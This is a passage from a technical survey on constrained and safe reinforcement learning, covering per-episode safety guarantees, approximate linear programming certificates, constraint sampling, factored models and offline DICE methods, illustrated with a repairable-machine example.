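Training may run thousands of unsafe policies before it reaches a safe one. Efroni and colleagues use the optimistic program to choose a policy for each episode, then update the counts. Optimism makes the learner try actions it knows little about, and the resulting data correct its mistakes. Efroni and colleagues prove that the sum of the amounts by which the policies' expected costs exceed the limit over K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks to zero as K grows, but no particular episode is guaranteed to meet the limit.

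They could bound only the signed sum for their faster algorithms, which adjust multipliers instead of solving a constrained program. In that sum, episodes below the limit offset those above it. A learner that runs the machine with "always fast" in 29% of episodes and "always slow" in the rest has a signed sum of about zero, but its violations add up to about 64 in every 100 episodes.

Safety from the first episode requires prior knowledge, because a learner without data cannot tell which policies are safe. Bura and colleagues assume the learner has a baseline policy and knows its expected cost, which is below the limit. Their algorithm follows the baseline until it has enough data, then solves a program that is optimistic about rewards and the model but adds a penalty to the cost of every uncertain action. The penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the chosen model and the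 true one, so with high probability every policy the algorithm uses is safe.

Such penalties are simple to compute but can be much too cautious. In the machine's estimated model, the future discounted cost could be anything from 0 to 10, so an error of 0.05 in the break probability might add 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to the cost of each fast step. This penalty doubles the expected cost of running fast and lowers the best reward to 10.55. The worst-case certificate uses the actual difference in cost between "broken" and "working", which is 0.91 rather than 10, and so allows a reward of 11.01.

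The time spent on the baseline is also long in theory, growing as S²AH⁴ divided by the square of the baseline's margin. For one of Bura and colleagues' test problems, with three states, two actions, six steps and a margin of 2.4, this formula gives about 4,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a second, on media streaming with 21 buffer levels and ten steps, it gives about 550,000. In both tests, averaged over 20 runs, their algorithm had no violations, while the optimistic method of Efroni and colleagues had many. An earlier safe algorithm also had none, but it kept returning to the baseline and learned much more slowly.

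*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) reduces the dependence on a good baseline. Its algorithm first uses the given baseline to find a policy with at least half the largest possible margin, then uses that policy as the new baseline. If the given baseline has margin b and the largest possible margin is B, the total loss of reward over K episodes grows as √K/B + 1/(bB), compared with √K/b for the earlier approach. With b = 0.01, B = 1 and K = 10,000, the new expression equals 200 and the earlier one 10,000. Zuo and Stradi prove that the new dependence on K and the margins is the best possible, up to logarithms. The bound holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the transition probabilities and average costs stay fixed.

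The guarantee covers every episode, but it relies on a random choice. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses between the baseline and a new policy, with probabilities that keep their average estimated cost within the limit. The chosen policy may still exceed the limit, as with the earlier random choice between "always fast" and "always slow".

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extends safe learning to several rewards at once. It covers limits on the expected cost of a single step as well as on the total. Its algorithm can explore once and later compute a safe policy for any weighting of the rewards, without new data.

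The guarantees compare as follows. All concern expected cost, and almost all hold only with high probability.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | the sum of all violations | some policy meets the limits |
| Efroni and colleagues, multipliers | the signed sum | some policy meets the limits with a margin |
| Vaswani and colleagues, strict version | the returned policy | a simulator and a margin |
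| Liu and colleagues, strict version | the returned policy | a margin |
| Bura and colleagues | every episode | a known safe policy with a margin, and its cost |
| Zuo and Stradi | every episode, averaged over the coin toss | a known safe policy with a margin, and upper bounds on its costs |
| Li and colleagues | every episode | a known safe policy with a margin, and its costs |

Li and colleagues' learner does not need to know the baseline's costs in advance, because it can estimate them cautiously. If it has no baseline either, it must find one, and the total violation is then bounded by a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes.

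The recorded counts define a confidence set, and a checker can use it to apply the worst-case test to the final policy, whichever algorithm produced it, without trusting the learner. Whether the set contains the true model does not depend on which policy the operator picks. The operator can therefore try any number of policies on the same data, and Grand-Clément notes that the chosen policy's worst-case figure still holds with at least the set's stated probability. The intervals must account for the learner choosing what to sample as it went along, and Bura and colleagues do this by making them hold in all episodes at once.

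## What happens when the value function is approximated?

All the certificates so far contain at least one number per state, which is far too many to store for the warehouse robot with 100 shelves. Approximate linear programming replaces the table of values with a formula. The designer picks K basis functions φ₁, …, φ_K, which are fixed functions of the state, and restricts the value function to weighted sums of them:

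V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_Kφ_K(s).

For the warehouse, one basis function might be the number of full shelves and another the distance to the charger. The unknowns of the dual program are now the K weights and the multiplier λ, however many states there are. Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed the method in 1985. In 2003, de Farias and Van Roy proved in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* that its error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the chosen basis functions allow. Their problem had no cost limits, but λ enters the dual inequalities linearly, as the weights do, so the method also applies to problems with cost limits.

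### Sound bounds and false visit counts

Restricting V to weighted sums of basis functions affects the two linear programs very differently. Any V and λ that satisfy the dual inequalities give an upper bound on the reward of every permitted policy. The restriction may exclude the best V, which raises the lowest available bound, but the bound is still valid.

Visit counts lose their meaning, because each V(s) is the dual weight on the flow constraint for state s. With only K weights to choose, only K combinations of the flow constraints remain. Let g(s) be the arrivals at s minus the visits to s, which is zero for a true occupancy measure. The restricted program requires only

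Σ φᵢ(s) g(s) = 0, for each basis function φᵢ,

so a surplus of visits in one state can cancel a shortage in another.

Suppose we approximate the machine's value function with a single basis function, equal to 1 in both states. The only flow condition left is that the counts sum to 10. The program then maximizes 2x(fast) + x(slow) with x(repair) at most 0.9, and its solution is x(fast) = 10, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 0. No policy has these counts, since ten fast steps would lead to 4.5 discounted repairs. The extraction formula turns these counts into the policy "always fast", whose true cost is 3.10, above the limit of 0.9.

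On the dual side, V is a constant v, and the inequality for "fast" is v ≥ 2 + 0.9v. The lowest upper bound on reward is therefore 20, which is correct but far above the true optimum of 11.1. For cost, the best bound a constant supersolution gives is 10, the same bound that came from repairing u = 0, which is also correct but useless.

More basis functions tighten the bounds, but the visit counts may still be unusable. A corner solution has at most as many positive unknowns as equations. With a million states, 50 basis functions and one cost limit, at most 51 counts are positive, so the extraction formula leaves the policy undefined in nearly every state.

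The operator therefore needs another way to choose a policy, and a separate certificate for its cost. One common choice is the greedy policy, which takes the action with the best immediate reward plus discounted expected V at the next state. The operator then looks for a supersolution among the weighted sums of basis functions. For the machine policy that runs fast with probability 0.2, single basis functions of different shapes give these bounds:

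| φ(working) | φ(broken) | Lowest proven bound on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 2.2 | none |

The true cost is 0.826. The second function gives a bound slightly too high to prove that the cost is within the limit of 0.9, and the third gives a bound low enough to prove it. With the last function, no weight satisfies both inequalities. Including a constant function prevents this, because a large enough constant is always a supersolution.

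Since one supersolution can cover many policies, the operator can also fix u first and choose the policy afterward. In a large model, a controller could compute the permitted probabilities for each state when it reaches that state, without storing a policy. This still requires a proof that every state has at least one permitted choice.

### How loose the bounds can be

Let V* be the optimal value function, and let δ be the largest error, over all states, of the weighted sum that fits V* best. If some weighted sum of the basis functions is constant, de Farias and Van Roy's simpler theorem bounds the average error of the linear program's solution by

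2δ / (1−γ).

The average uses the state weights from the program's objective. The proof of the bound starts with the best fit, which is within δ of V* everywhere and so violates each inequality by at most (1+γ)δ. Adding (1+γ)δ/(1−γ) to every value makes all the inequalities hold, and the result is within 2δ/(1−γ) of V*. The linear program finds the admissible sum with the lowest average, so its average error is also at most 2δ/(1−γ).

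The same argument applies with a cost limit if V* is the optimal value function under the optimal multiplier. In the machine example, V* is 10 in "working" and 7.78 in "broken", so the best constant approximation is off by 1.11 in each state. By the theorem, the resulting bound on reward is at most 22.2 too high, and the actual error is 8.9. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor 2/(1−γ) from 20 to 200.

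In practice nobody knows δ, because computing it would require knowing V*. A certificate doesn't depend on δ, since satisfying the inequalities is enough to make the bound valid. The theorem gives a reason to look for better basis functions.

Any positive weights in the objective give V* in the exact program, but in the approximate one the choice of weights determines where V is accurate. Using the starting distribution as the weights gives the lowest upper bound on reward, but V may then be poor in states reached later. De Farias and Van Roy show that a greedy policy loses at most 1/(1−γ) times the average error of V, weighted by how often that policy visits each state. They therefore suggest weights that reflect likely visits. This is somewhat circular because the visits depend on the policy, which depends on the weights.

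### Lyapunov functions

On a large state space, δ can be huge because of states that rarely occur. For example, suppose a queue grows by one with probability 1/3 and otherwise shrinks by one, and each step costs the square of the queue's length x. With suitable costs at the two ends, the exact cost function is a quadratic in x. If the basis functions are 1 and x², the linear term is missing, and for a queue that can hold 1,000 jobs the best fit is off by up to about 125 times that term's coefficient. With γ = 0.9, the simple theorem then gives a bound on the average error of 2,500 times the coefficient, and this bound grows with the queue's capacity. But because the queue is usually short, just dropping the linear term gives an average error about equal to the coefficient.

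de Farias and Van Roy's main theorem measures errors relative to a Lyapunov function, a positive function L with

γ × (expected next L) ≤ β L(s), for every state and action,

where β is below 1. If L is a weighted sum of the basis functions, the average error is at most

(2 × average of L) / (1−β) × (smallest possible maximum of |error| / L).

A constant L gives the earlier bound. For the queue, they use L = x² + 2/(1−γ), for which β is at most 0.95. The bound is then about 103 times the missing coefficient, which is still a hundred times the error of the obvious fit, but it no longer grows with the number of states.

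MIT's *Lecture Note 17* (2004) applies the theorem to a network of queues, with L equal to the average queue length plus a constant. The bound does not depend on how many queues there are.

Lyapunov functions also improve the ε/(1−γ) rule for repairing a failed supersolution. If the candidate fails the test by at most εL(s) in each state s, adding εL(s)/(1−β) to it makes it a supersolution. This correction is small in ordinary states and large only where L is large.

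### One inequality per state and action

Basis functions reduce the number of unknowns but not the number of inequalities. de Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, keep only a random sample. They prove that if the sample has at least

(4/ε) (K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/q))

inequalities, then with probability at least 1 − q, any weights that satisfy the sample violate at most a fraction ε of all the inequalities. The fraction is measured by the sampling distribution. For 50 basis functions, ε = 1% and q = 5%, the formula gives about 143,000 samples, whether the model has a million states or 10³⁰.

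The remaining 1% can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a single state has a cost of 1 per step and the sampling distribution gives it a probability of one in a million. The function u = 0 satisfies every other inequality, and 143,000 samples miss the costly state 87% of the time. The operator would then appear to have proved that the cost is zero. But a policy that enters that state on its first move and stays there has a cost of 9 when γ = 0.9. De Farias and Van Roy point out that the sampled program, unlike the full approximate program, does not always give a one-sided bound on the optimal values.

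They also bound how much sampling the inequalities worsens the approximation, but only if the sampling distribution is based on how often an optimal policy visits each state. They call this a major weakness, because the method is supposed to find the optimal policy. The theorem also requires a bounded set of allowed weights, since the sampled program may otherwise have no finite solution. For a class of queueing networks, the number of sampled inequalities required grows at most quadratically with the number of queues.

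Sampling can still produce good policies. In the earlier paper *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, de Farias and Van Roy fitted a quadratic function to a network of eight queues using 5,000 sampled states. Over 50 million simulated steps, the resulting policy had more than 10% fewer jobs waiting than the best of three standard rules. This result was measured on one network, after they tuned one parameter of the sampling distribution.

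For the cost of a fixed policy, sampling can give a statistical guarantee. Let e(s) be the amount by which u fails the supersolution test in state s, negative if there is slack. For any u,

expected cost = Σ ρ(s) u(s) + Σ m(s) e(s),

where m(s) is the discounted number of visits to s. For the machine's best permitted policy with u = 0, the test fails by 1 in "broken", which has 0.9 discounted visits, so the formula gives the correct cost of 0.9. The operator can sample states in proportion to m by simulating the policy, stopping with probability 1−γ after each step, and recording the last state. If u was fixed in advance and about 3,000 independent samples contain no failure, then with 95% confidence failures make up at most 0.1% of discounted visits. With γ = 0.9 and no failure larger than 1, they add at most 0.01 to the cost. Estimating the cost to within 0.01 directly from simulated runs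 would take about 1.5 million of them by Hoeffding's inequality. A good u therefore makes testing far more efficient, though the result is still only a confidence statement.

### Checking every state without listing them

A proof has to cover every state, and some models have enough structure to make this possible. Suppose an operator has 100 identical, independent machines, with a limit of 90 on their total expected cost. Summing the original machine's values, u(working) = 0.9 and u(broken) = 1.81, over the fleet gives a supersolution for all 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, because the joint inequality is the sum of 100 single-machine inequalities that each hold.

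Usually the parts interact. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues use the example of an administrator who looks after a network of computers and can reboot one at each step. A computer is more likely to fail if its neighbor has failed. This is a factored model, in which the state consists of separate variables and the next value of each depends on only a few others. If each basis function also depends on only a few variables, the amount by which an inequality fails is a sum of small functions. For four computers in a ring, it might have the form

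F = f₁(x₁,x₂) + f₂(x₁,x₃) + f₃(x₂,x₄) + f₄(x₃,x₄).

The inequality holds in every state if the maximum of F is at most zero. Variable elimination finds this maximum one variable at a time. Only f₃ and f₄ involve x₄, so for each of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃ we choose the x₄ that makes f₃ + f₄ largest. We store the four results as a new function e(x₂,x₃) and eliminate x₃ in the same way. Elimination takes 31 additions and comparisons (23 by the paper's count), compared with 63 for listing all 16 states. For 100 computers in a ring, elimination takes about 1,200 operations, while listing would cover 10³⁰ states.

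The same idea helps to find the weights. Guestrin and colleagues replace each stored maximum with a new unknown, which must be at least as large as every alternative it stands for. This gives a much smaller linear program that is exactly equivalent to the original, and they used it to solve problems with over 10⁴⁰ states. In their experiments, approximate policy iteration, which fits each policy's values with the basis functions, usually found better policies when both methods used the same functions. But linear programming was fast enough to use more functions, and with them it found better policies than policy iteration did.

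A cost limit can be added to this program if the cost is a sum of local terms, such as the number of failed computers, because λ is just another weight.

How well elimination works depends on the pattern of interactions. The stored functions can involve many variables, and the size of their tables grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the terms link neighbors on a square grid, a 10 × 10 grid needs tables with about a thousand entries, but a 40 × 40 grid needs about a trillion. Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, though good heuristics exist.

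Elimination can also check weights found by another method, such as constraint sampling. An operator could use it to compute the largest violation over all states exactly, then repair that violation. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) uses elimination inside the solver. For any proposed weights, elimination either confirms that they satisfy every inequality or finds a violated one to add. This takes polynomial time if an efficient elimination order is available.

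### A verified solver for factored models

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified Guestrin and colleagues' version of approximate policy iteration in Isabelle/HOL. The algorithm represents a policy as an ordered list of rules, such as "if computer 3 has failed and computer 4 is working, reboot computer 3". The policy takes the action given by the first rule that matches the state. For each rule, variable elimination finds the largest error in V over all the states where that rule applies.

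The linear programming solver is unverified, but a verified checker uses the dual solution to confirm each answer in exact arithmetic. If the weights stop changing, V differs from the optimal values by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error, or 18 times that error for γ = 0.9. The proof took about 20,000 lines and uncovered what appears to be an oversight in the original algorithm, which left out some of the variables that affect the choice of action.

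Their tests used rings of computers:

| Computers | States | Inequalities in the linear program | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 16,378 | 6.7 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 36,058 | 21.0 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 63,418 | 58.3 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 79,978 | 92.2 |

Going from 17 computers to 19 quadruples the number of states but increases the number of inequalities by only 26%. The larger network has about half a million states, fewer than the models that Storm handled. But if the administrator does nothing, any state can lead to any other, so an explicit list would need about 275 billion transition probabilities for that action alone.

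The exact mode of SoPlex could not find a solution for rings of more than 19 computers. The solver is therefore the bottleneck, and it took about a third of the time on the largest ring. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz suggest switching to a fast floating-point solver and certifying a bound on its error. Their software does not support cost limits, but the same rule-by-rule check, with cost in place of reward, would measure the error that a cost certificate has to correct for.

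### Adding inequalities together

For models without such structure, *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvari, 2017) replaces the inequalities with a small number of weighted sums of them. The weights are nonnegative, so any V that satisfies the original inequalities also satisfies the sums. But a V that satisfies the sums can violate some of the original inequalities, so a solution to the smaller program may not be a valid bound.

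The machine example shows how much the bound depends on the weights given to the inequalities. For the policy that runs fast with probability 0.2 and a constant u, the two inequalities are 0.1u ≥ 0 for "working" and 0.1u ≥ 1 for "broken". With a weight of 99 on the first and 1 on the second, their sum is 10u ≥ 1. The smallest solution, u = 0.1, understates the true cost by a factor of about eight. If the weights are instead the policy's visit counts, 9.174 and 0.826, the sum is u ≥ 0.826, which gives the exact cost. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain that, in general, the weights stand in for the dual variable, which in the exact program is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, so good weights have to approximate that measure.

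Their error bound has the same form as the Lyapunov bound, with 2.5δ in place of δ and an extra term for the lost inequalities. Unlike the 2004 sampling bound, it does not depend on how well a sampling distribution matches an optimal policy's visits. Keeping the inequalities of well-chosen states can control the extra term. If the basis functions take only the values 0 and 1, one state for each combination of values is enough. Twenty such functions could still require about a million states, and with the basis functions 1, s and s², the inequalities of every state have to be kept. *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (2020) improves the error bound for programs of this kind. But both bounds depend on how well the basis functions fit the unknown optimal values, so a checker cannot evaluate either bound.

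Restricting the visit counts is safe if every candidate comes from a real policy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention that including the occupancy measures of a few known policies can keep an approximate program over visit counts feasible. If the program is limited to averages of these measures, every solution satisfies the flow constraints. For the machine, averaging "always fast" and "always slow" is enough to reach the optimum of 11.1. In general, the best average may fall well short of the best policy, but the cost computed for it is correct.

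*Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) replaces the inequalities with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as an inequality approaches equality. An exact minimizer therefore satisfies every inequality with some slack, which would help protect a certificate from rounding. The error shrinks in proportion to the penalty's strength η, but the guarantee is loose. For 100 states and four actions, with all penalty weights set to 1, the theorem places the largest error between η and 640,000η. The penalty also has terms for every state, so it does not make a large model easier to check.

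Choosing basis functions by hand takes insight into the problem. Pakiman et al. (2020), in *Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs*, draw them at random instead, and *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) studies learning them. The same supersolution test works for both kinds. However, a random or learned function often depends on all the variables at once, and variable elimination then doesn't reduce the computation. Certificates built from polynomials or neural networks need other checking methods.

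### Models that are exactly linear

Recent theory often assumes that the approximation error is zero. In a linear Markov decision process, d known functions of the state and action determine the transition probabilities:

P(s′|s,a) = Σ φᵢ(s,a) μᵢ(s′).

Rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same φᵢ. The expected value of any function V of the next state is also a weighted sum of the φᵢ, namely Σ φᵢ(s,a) [Σ μᵢ(s′) V(s′)], where the inner sum runs over s′. Every policy's expected cost, as a function of the state and the first action, is therefore exactly such a sum, and d equations determine its weights. A certificate needs only d numbers, but the coefficients of the equations are still sums over all states, so an exact check requires a formula for those sums.

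*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a learning algorithm for linear constrained models with a single constraint. The algorithm keeps every episode within the limit, its total loss of reward over K episodes grows as √K, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states. Earlier algorithms for these models either violated the constraint or took exponential time. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) shows that when learning from a simulator, after enough updates of the multiplier, the returned policy exceeds its limit by at most five times an error term for the estimated values.

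These guarantees rely on the transitions being linear in the chosen functions, which is a much stronger condition than approximating one value function well. Small deviations from linearity can matter. Suppose the linear model gives the probability of every next-step event to within 0.001, and costs are between 0 and 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, future costs vary by at most 10, so the error in one step's expected discounted cost is at most 0.009. Repairing the certificate adds 0.09, a tenth of the machine's limit. With γ = 0.99, the same deviation adds 9.9.

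## What happens when the occupancy measure itself is estimated by a neural network?

Checking an approximate value function requires a model, but often the only thing available is a dataset of steps recorded while an older policy was running. Learning from such a dataset without further experiments is called offline reinforcement learning. DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods apply the linear program in this setting. They train neural networks to estimate how a policy's occupancy measure differs from the data's distribution, then compute the policy's reward and cost from that estimate.

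### Reweighting old data

Let D(s,a) be the fraction of recorded steps with action a in state s. The correction ratio of a policy with visit counts x is

w(s,a) = (1−γ) x(s,a) / D(s,a),

where the factor 1−γ makes the counts sum to 1, as D does. The policy's expected discounted cost is then 1/(1−γ) times the average of w(s,a) c(s,a) over the data.

Suppose the operator has 1,000 recorded steps of the machine: 400 fast, 400 slow and 200 repairs. The best permitted policy has counts of 2, 7.1 and 0.9, so its ratios are 0.5, 1.775 and 0.45. Only repairs have a cost, so the formula gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.9, which is the correct value, without anyone having run the policy.

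An older technique, importance sampling, weights each recorded run by the product of its action-probability ratios. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, that run gets a weight of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and far outweighs the others. Correction ratios avoid these products. In *DualDICE*, Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019) showed how to estimate the correction ratios without knowing which policies produced the data.

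Their derivation starts with an arbitrary function y(s,a) and minimizes

½ E_D[y²] − (1−γ) Σ x(s,a) y(s,a),

where E_D is the average over the data. For each state and action this is a parabola in y, and its lowest point is y = w. The second term still contains the unknown x. To remove it, we treat y as an immediate cost and let q be its value function, so that

q(s,a) = y(s,a) + γ E[q(s′,a′)],

where the new policy chooses a′. The expected discounted total of y is Σ x(s,a) y(s,a), and it also equals the average of q at the start. The objective becomes

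½ E_D[(q(s,a) − γ E[q(s′,a′)])²] − (1−γ) E[q(s₀,a₀)],

which needs only recorded steps, starting states and the new policy's action probabilities. At the minimum, the expression inside the square equals w.

The remaining obstacle is that the square contains an average over next states, but each recorded step has only one next state. If that state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, the square of the average is 1, while the average of the squares is 2. Nachum and colleagues replace ½z² with the maximum over v of vz − ½v², which is linear in z, and train a second network to supply v. At the solution, v is the correction ratio. *GenDICE* (2020), which extends the approach to long-run averages, points out that the derivation requires γ below 1.

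### Finding the policy and its ratios together

DualDICE evaluates a policy that someone has already chosen. OptiDICE (2021) instead looks for the best policy, and Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, add cost limits. They start from the linear program over visit counts and subtract a penalty for moving away from the data. In terms of correction ratios, the problem is to

maximize E_D[ w(s,a) r(s,a) − α f(w(s,a)) ]

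subject to the flow constraints, E_D[w(s,a) c(s,a)] ≤ (1−γ)d, and w ≥ 0.

The function f is convex and zero at w = 1, such as f(w) = ½(w−1)². A larger α keeps the policy closer to the recorded behavior.

As in the ordinary dual, each flow constraint gets a weight V(s) and the cost limit gets a multiplier λ. Moving the constraints into the objective gives

E_D[ w(s,a) e(s,a) − α f(w(s,a)) ] + (1−γ) (E[V(s₀)] + λd),

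where e(s,a) = r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The quantity e(s,a) is the amount by which the dual inequality for (s,a) fails. For fixed V and λ, we can maximize over w separately for each state and action. With the quadratic f, the result is

w(s,a) = max(0, 1 + e(s,a)/α).

As α shrinks to zero, e must also go to zero wherever w stays positive, which is complementary slackness.

Substituting this w leaves a convex function of V and λ to minimize, which can be estimated from recorded steps and starting states. *AlberDICE* (2023) describes this reduction to one convex problem as one of OptiDICE's main contributions. Most other offline methods for constrained problems train a policy, a value function and a multiplier on three different objectives. In practice, a network represents V, and its value at a single recorded next state replaces E[V(s′)], which biases the objective unless transitions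 are deterministic.

### A cost estimate that looks like a certificate

The solution includes a cost estimate, E_D[w(s,a) c(s,a)]/(1−γ), which uses ratios the solver already has. It also resembles the earlier certificate that some policy meets all the limits, because multiplying w by D gives a table of visit counts that meets the same conditions.

In a finite model with known probabilities, the resemblance would be exact. With data, the flow constraints hold only for the recorded transitions. If a network represents V, training enforces only the combinations of these constraints that the network can express. The resulting visit counts can therefore be false, as they can with too few basis functions. The optimizer also favors policies whose costs the data happen to understate.

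Lee and colleagues saw the effect of these errors in their experiments. They generated 10,000 random finite problems with a cost limit of 0.1 and used between 10 and 2,000 recorded runs for each. When data were scarce, the policies found by solving the linear program for the estimated model badly exceeded the limit. Penalizing policies that strayed from the data helped when the policy that produced the data was safe, with a cost of 0.09, but not when its cost was 0.11. On simulated robots, policies trained with the plain version of their method often exceeded the limit even though 80% of the recorded runs were safe.

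To fix this, they apply the limit to a pessimistic cost estimate. An adversary may reweight the recorded steps to make the cost look as high as possible. The new weights must stay within KL divergence ε of the original ones, and the fixed ratios must still satisfy the flow constraints. In the machine example with ε = 0.002, the adversary can raise the estimated cost from 0.90 to about 0.95, so the operator would have to run fast less often. Using the pessimistic estimate made the learned policies much safer in both sets of experiments. But ε is a tuning parameter, so the estimate has no stated probability of being correct.

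### Semi-gradient training

OptiDICE was less successful on large problems than other offline methods, and later versions changed how V is trained. Changing V(s) affects e both at steps that leave s and at steps that arrive there. Semi-gradient training treats the value of the next state as a fixed target, so it ignores the effect on steps that arrive at s. This is common in deep reinforcement learning and makes training more stable. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on nine simulated locomotion datasets without cost limits. Its semi-gradient version, SemiDICE, scored 75 on average, and OptiDICE scored 49.

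They also discovered that the change breaks the cost estimate. In OptiDICE, the derivative of the objective with respect to V(s) is

(1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) w(s′,a′) D(s′,a′) − Σₐ w(s,a) D(s,a).

Setting this to zero gives the flow constraint for s. Semi-gradient training removes the middle term, the arrivals from other states. These methods also replace the starting distribution with the data's state distribution D(s), so the condition becomes

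Σₐ w(s,a) D(s,a) = D(s), or equivalently Σₐ w(s,a) π_D(a|s) = 1,

where π_D is the policy that describes the data. The resulting w is therefore a ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s)/π_D(a|s). It shows how the new policy's choices differ within each state but contains no information about how often the policy gets there.

For the machine, the recorded policy runs fast half the time and the best permitted policy does so 22% of the time, so the policy ratios are 0.44 for fast and 1.56 for slow. The "broken" state has only one action, repair, so its ratio is always 1. The cost estimate is therefore 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 2 for every policy, even "always slow", which never needs a repair, and no policy appears to meet the limit. If repairs made up only 5% of the data, the estimate would be 0.5 for every policy, and "always fast" would appear safe even though its true cost is 3.10.

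Policy ratios are still useful for choosing actions, which may explain why nobody worried about the fault in problems without cost limits. Kim and colleagues suggest that they also have an advantage over OptiDICE, which can set every ratio in a state to zero and leave the policy undefined there. Policy ratios average to 1 in each state, so at least one action always has a positive ratio.

To fix this, we can estimate the missing state ratio, which is the new policy's share of visits to s divided by D(s). The flow constraints determine this ratio uniquely once the policy ratios are fixed. Kim and colleagues find it by solving a second convex problem, with an extra network to reduce the bias from using single samples. In the machine example, the state ratio for "broken" is 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. Multiplying it by the policy ratio of 1 gives a weight of 0.45, which restores the correct cost of 0.9.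 Their full method, CORSDICE, uses the repaired estimate to adjust λ.

### Flow violations and estimation errors

To test the diagnosis, Kim and colleagues generated 300 random models with 30 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. They recorded 30 runs in each, using an equal mixture of the optimal policy and random actions, and estimated a model from these runs. They measured violation as the sum of the absolute errors in the flow constraints over all states. Only OptiDICE and the repaired ratios had no violation. SemiDICE and several related methods violated the flow constraints but satisfied the condition for policy ratios. Zero violation presumably refers to the estimated model, since 30 runs cannot determine the true probabilities exactly.

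The next experiment measured how well the ratios predict a policy's discounted reward on three locomotion tasks. The figures are root mean square errors:

| Ratios | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE, used directly | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| after the repair | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

These are errors in reward, but the fault also affects the cost estimate, which multiplies the same ratios by c instead of r. The repair removes most of the error, and an operator without access to the environment could not measure what remains.

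Kim and colleagues then compared constrained methods on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 offline tasks. Costs are multiples of the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation:

| Group | Tasks | COptiDICE cost | COptiDICE reward | CORSDICE cost | CORSDICE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 1.78 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | 1.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

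COptiDICE uses full gradients, so its violations must have some other cause.

These costs are all test averages over five training runs, with 20 episodes each. For each method, Kim and colleagues reported the agent with the highest reward among those that tested as safe, or the least unsafe agent if none did. Choosing agents by test cost favors those that were lucky in the test, and CORSDICE's cost is 0.97 to 0.99 of the limit on several tasks. The tests also measure undiscounted cost, whereas training limits discounted cost. Converting between the two limits assumes that cost arrives at a constant rate.

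*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) reports an average cost of 2.55 for COptiDICE on the same eight Bullet tasks, compared with Kim and colleagues' 1.47. The higher figure comes from the original benchmark, while Kim and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps. A difference this large for the same method shows how much such averages depend on the procedure.

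### From ratios to a policy

One possible cause of COptiDICE's violations is its last step, extracting a policy. If D is known, multiplying it by w gives visit counts, and the usual formula turns these into a policy. With continuous actions, COptiDICE instead trains a policy network to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by w. The deployed policy may then differ from the one whose cost is estimated from the ratios w.

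Ko and colleagues prove that this step can fail even with good ratios. In their example, which has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, weighted imitation finds the optimal policy with unlimited data, but with a finite sample the probability that it returns a worse policy stays above a fixed constant. *AlberDICE* describes a more severe failure when several agents each imitate their own part of a joint policy. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and under the best joint policy both keep left or both keep right, with equal probability. If they learn their parts separately, each chooses a side at random and they collide half the time.

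Ko and colleagues avoid having to extract a policy by making it one of the unknowns they solve for. On the Bullet tasks, their method had an average cost of 0.30 times the limit, compared with 1.96 for a variant that had to extract its policy. Its average cost was within the limit on every task, but some individual results exceeded it. On one drone task, the cost averaged 0.84 times the limit with a spread of 1.01, which is too large for every result to have been within the limit. The method's average reward was also low, at 0.30 compared with 0.55 for COptiDICE.

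### What the data must cover

A correction ratio exists only if the data contain every state-action pair that the policy visits. Nachum and colleagues assume this coverage and assume that no ratio exceeds some constant C. If the machine's records contain only slow steps, "fast" has no ratio, and the average recorded cost is zero however the steps are weighted. A missing action is easy to notice, but it is harder to tell how often a new policy would reach states that are rare in the data, because that depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

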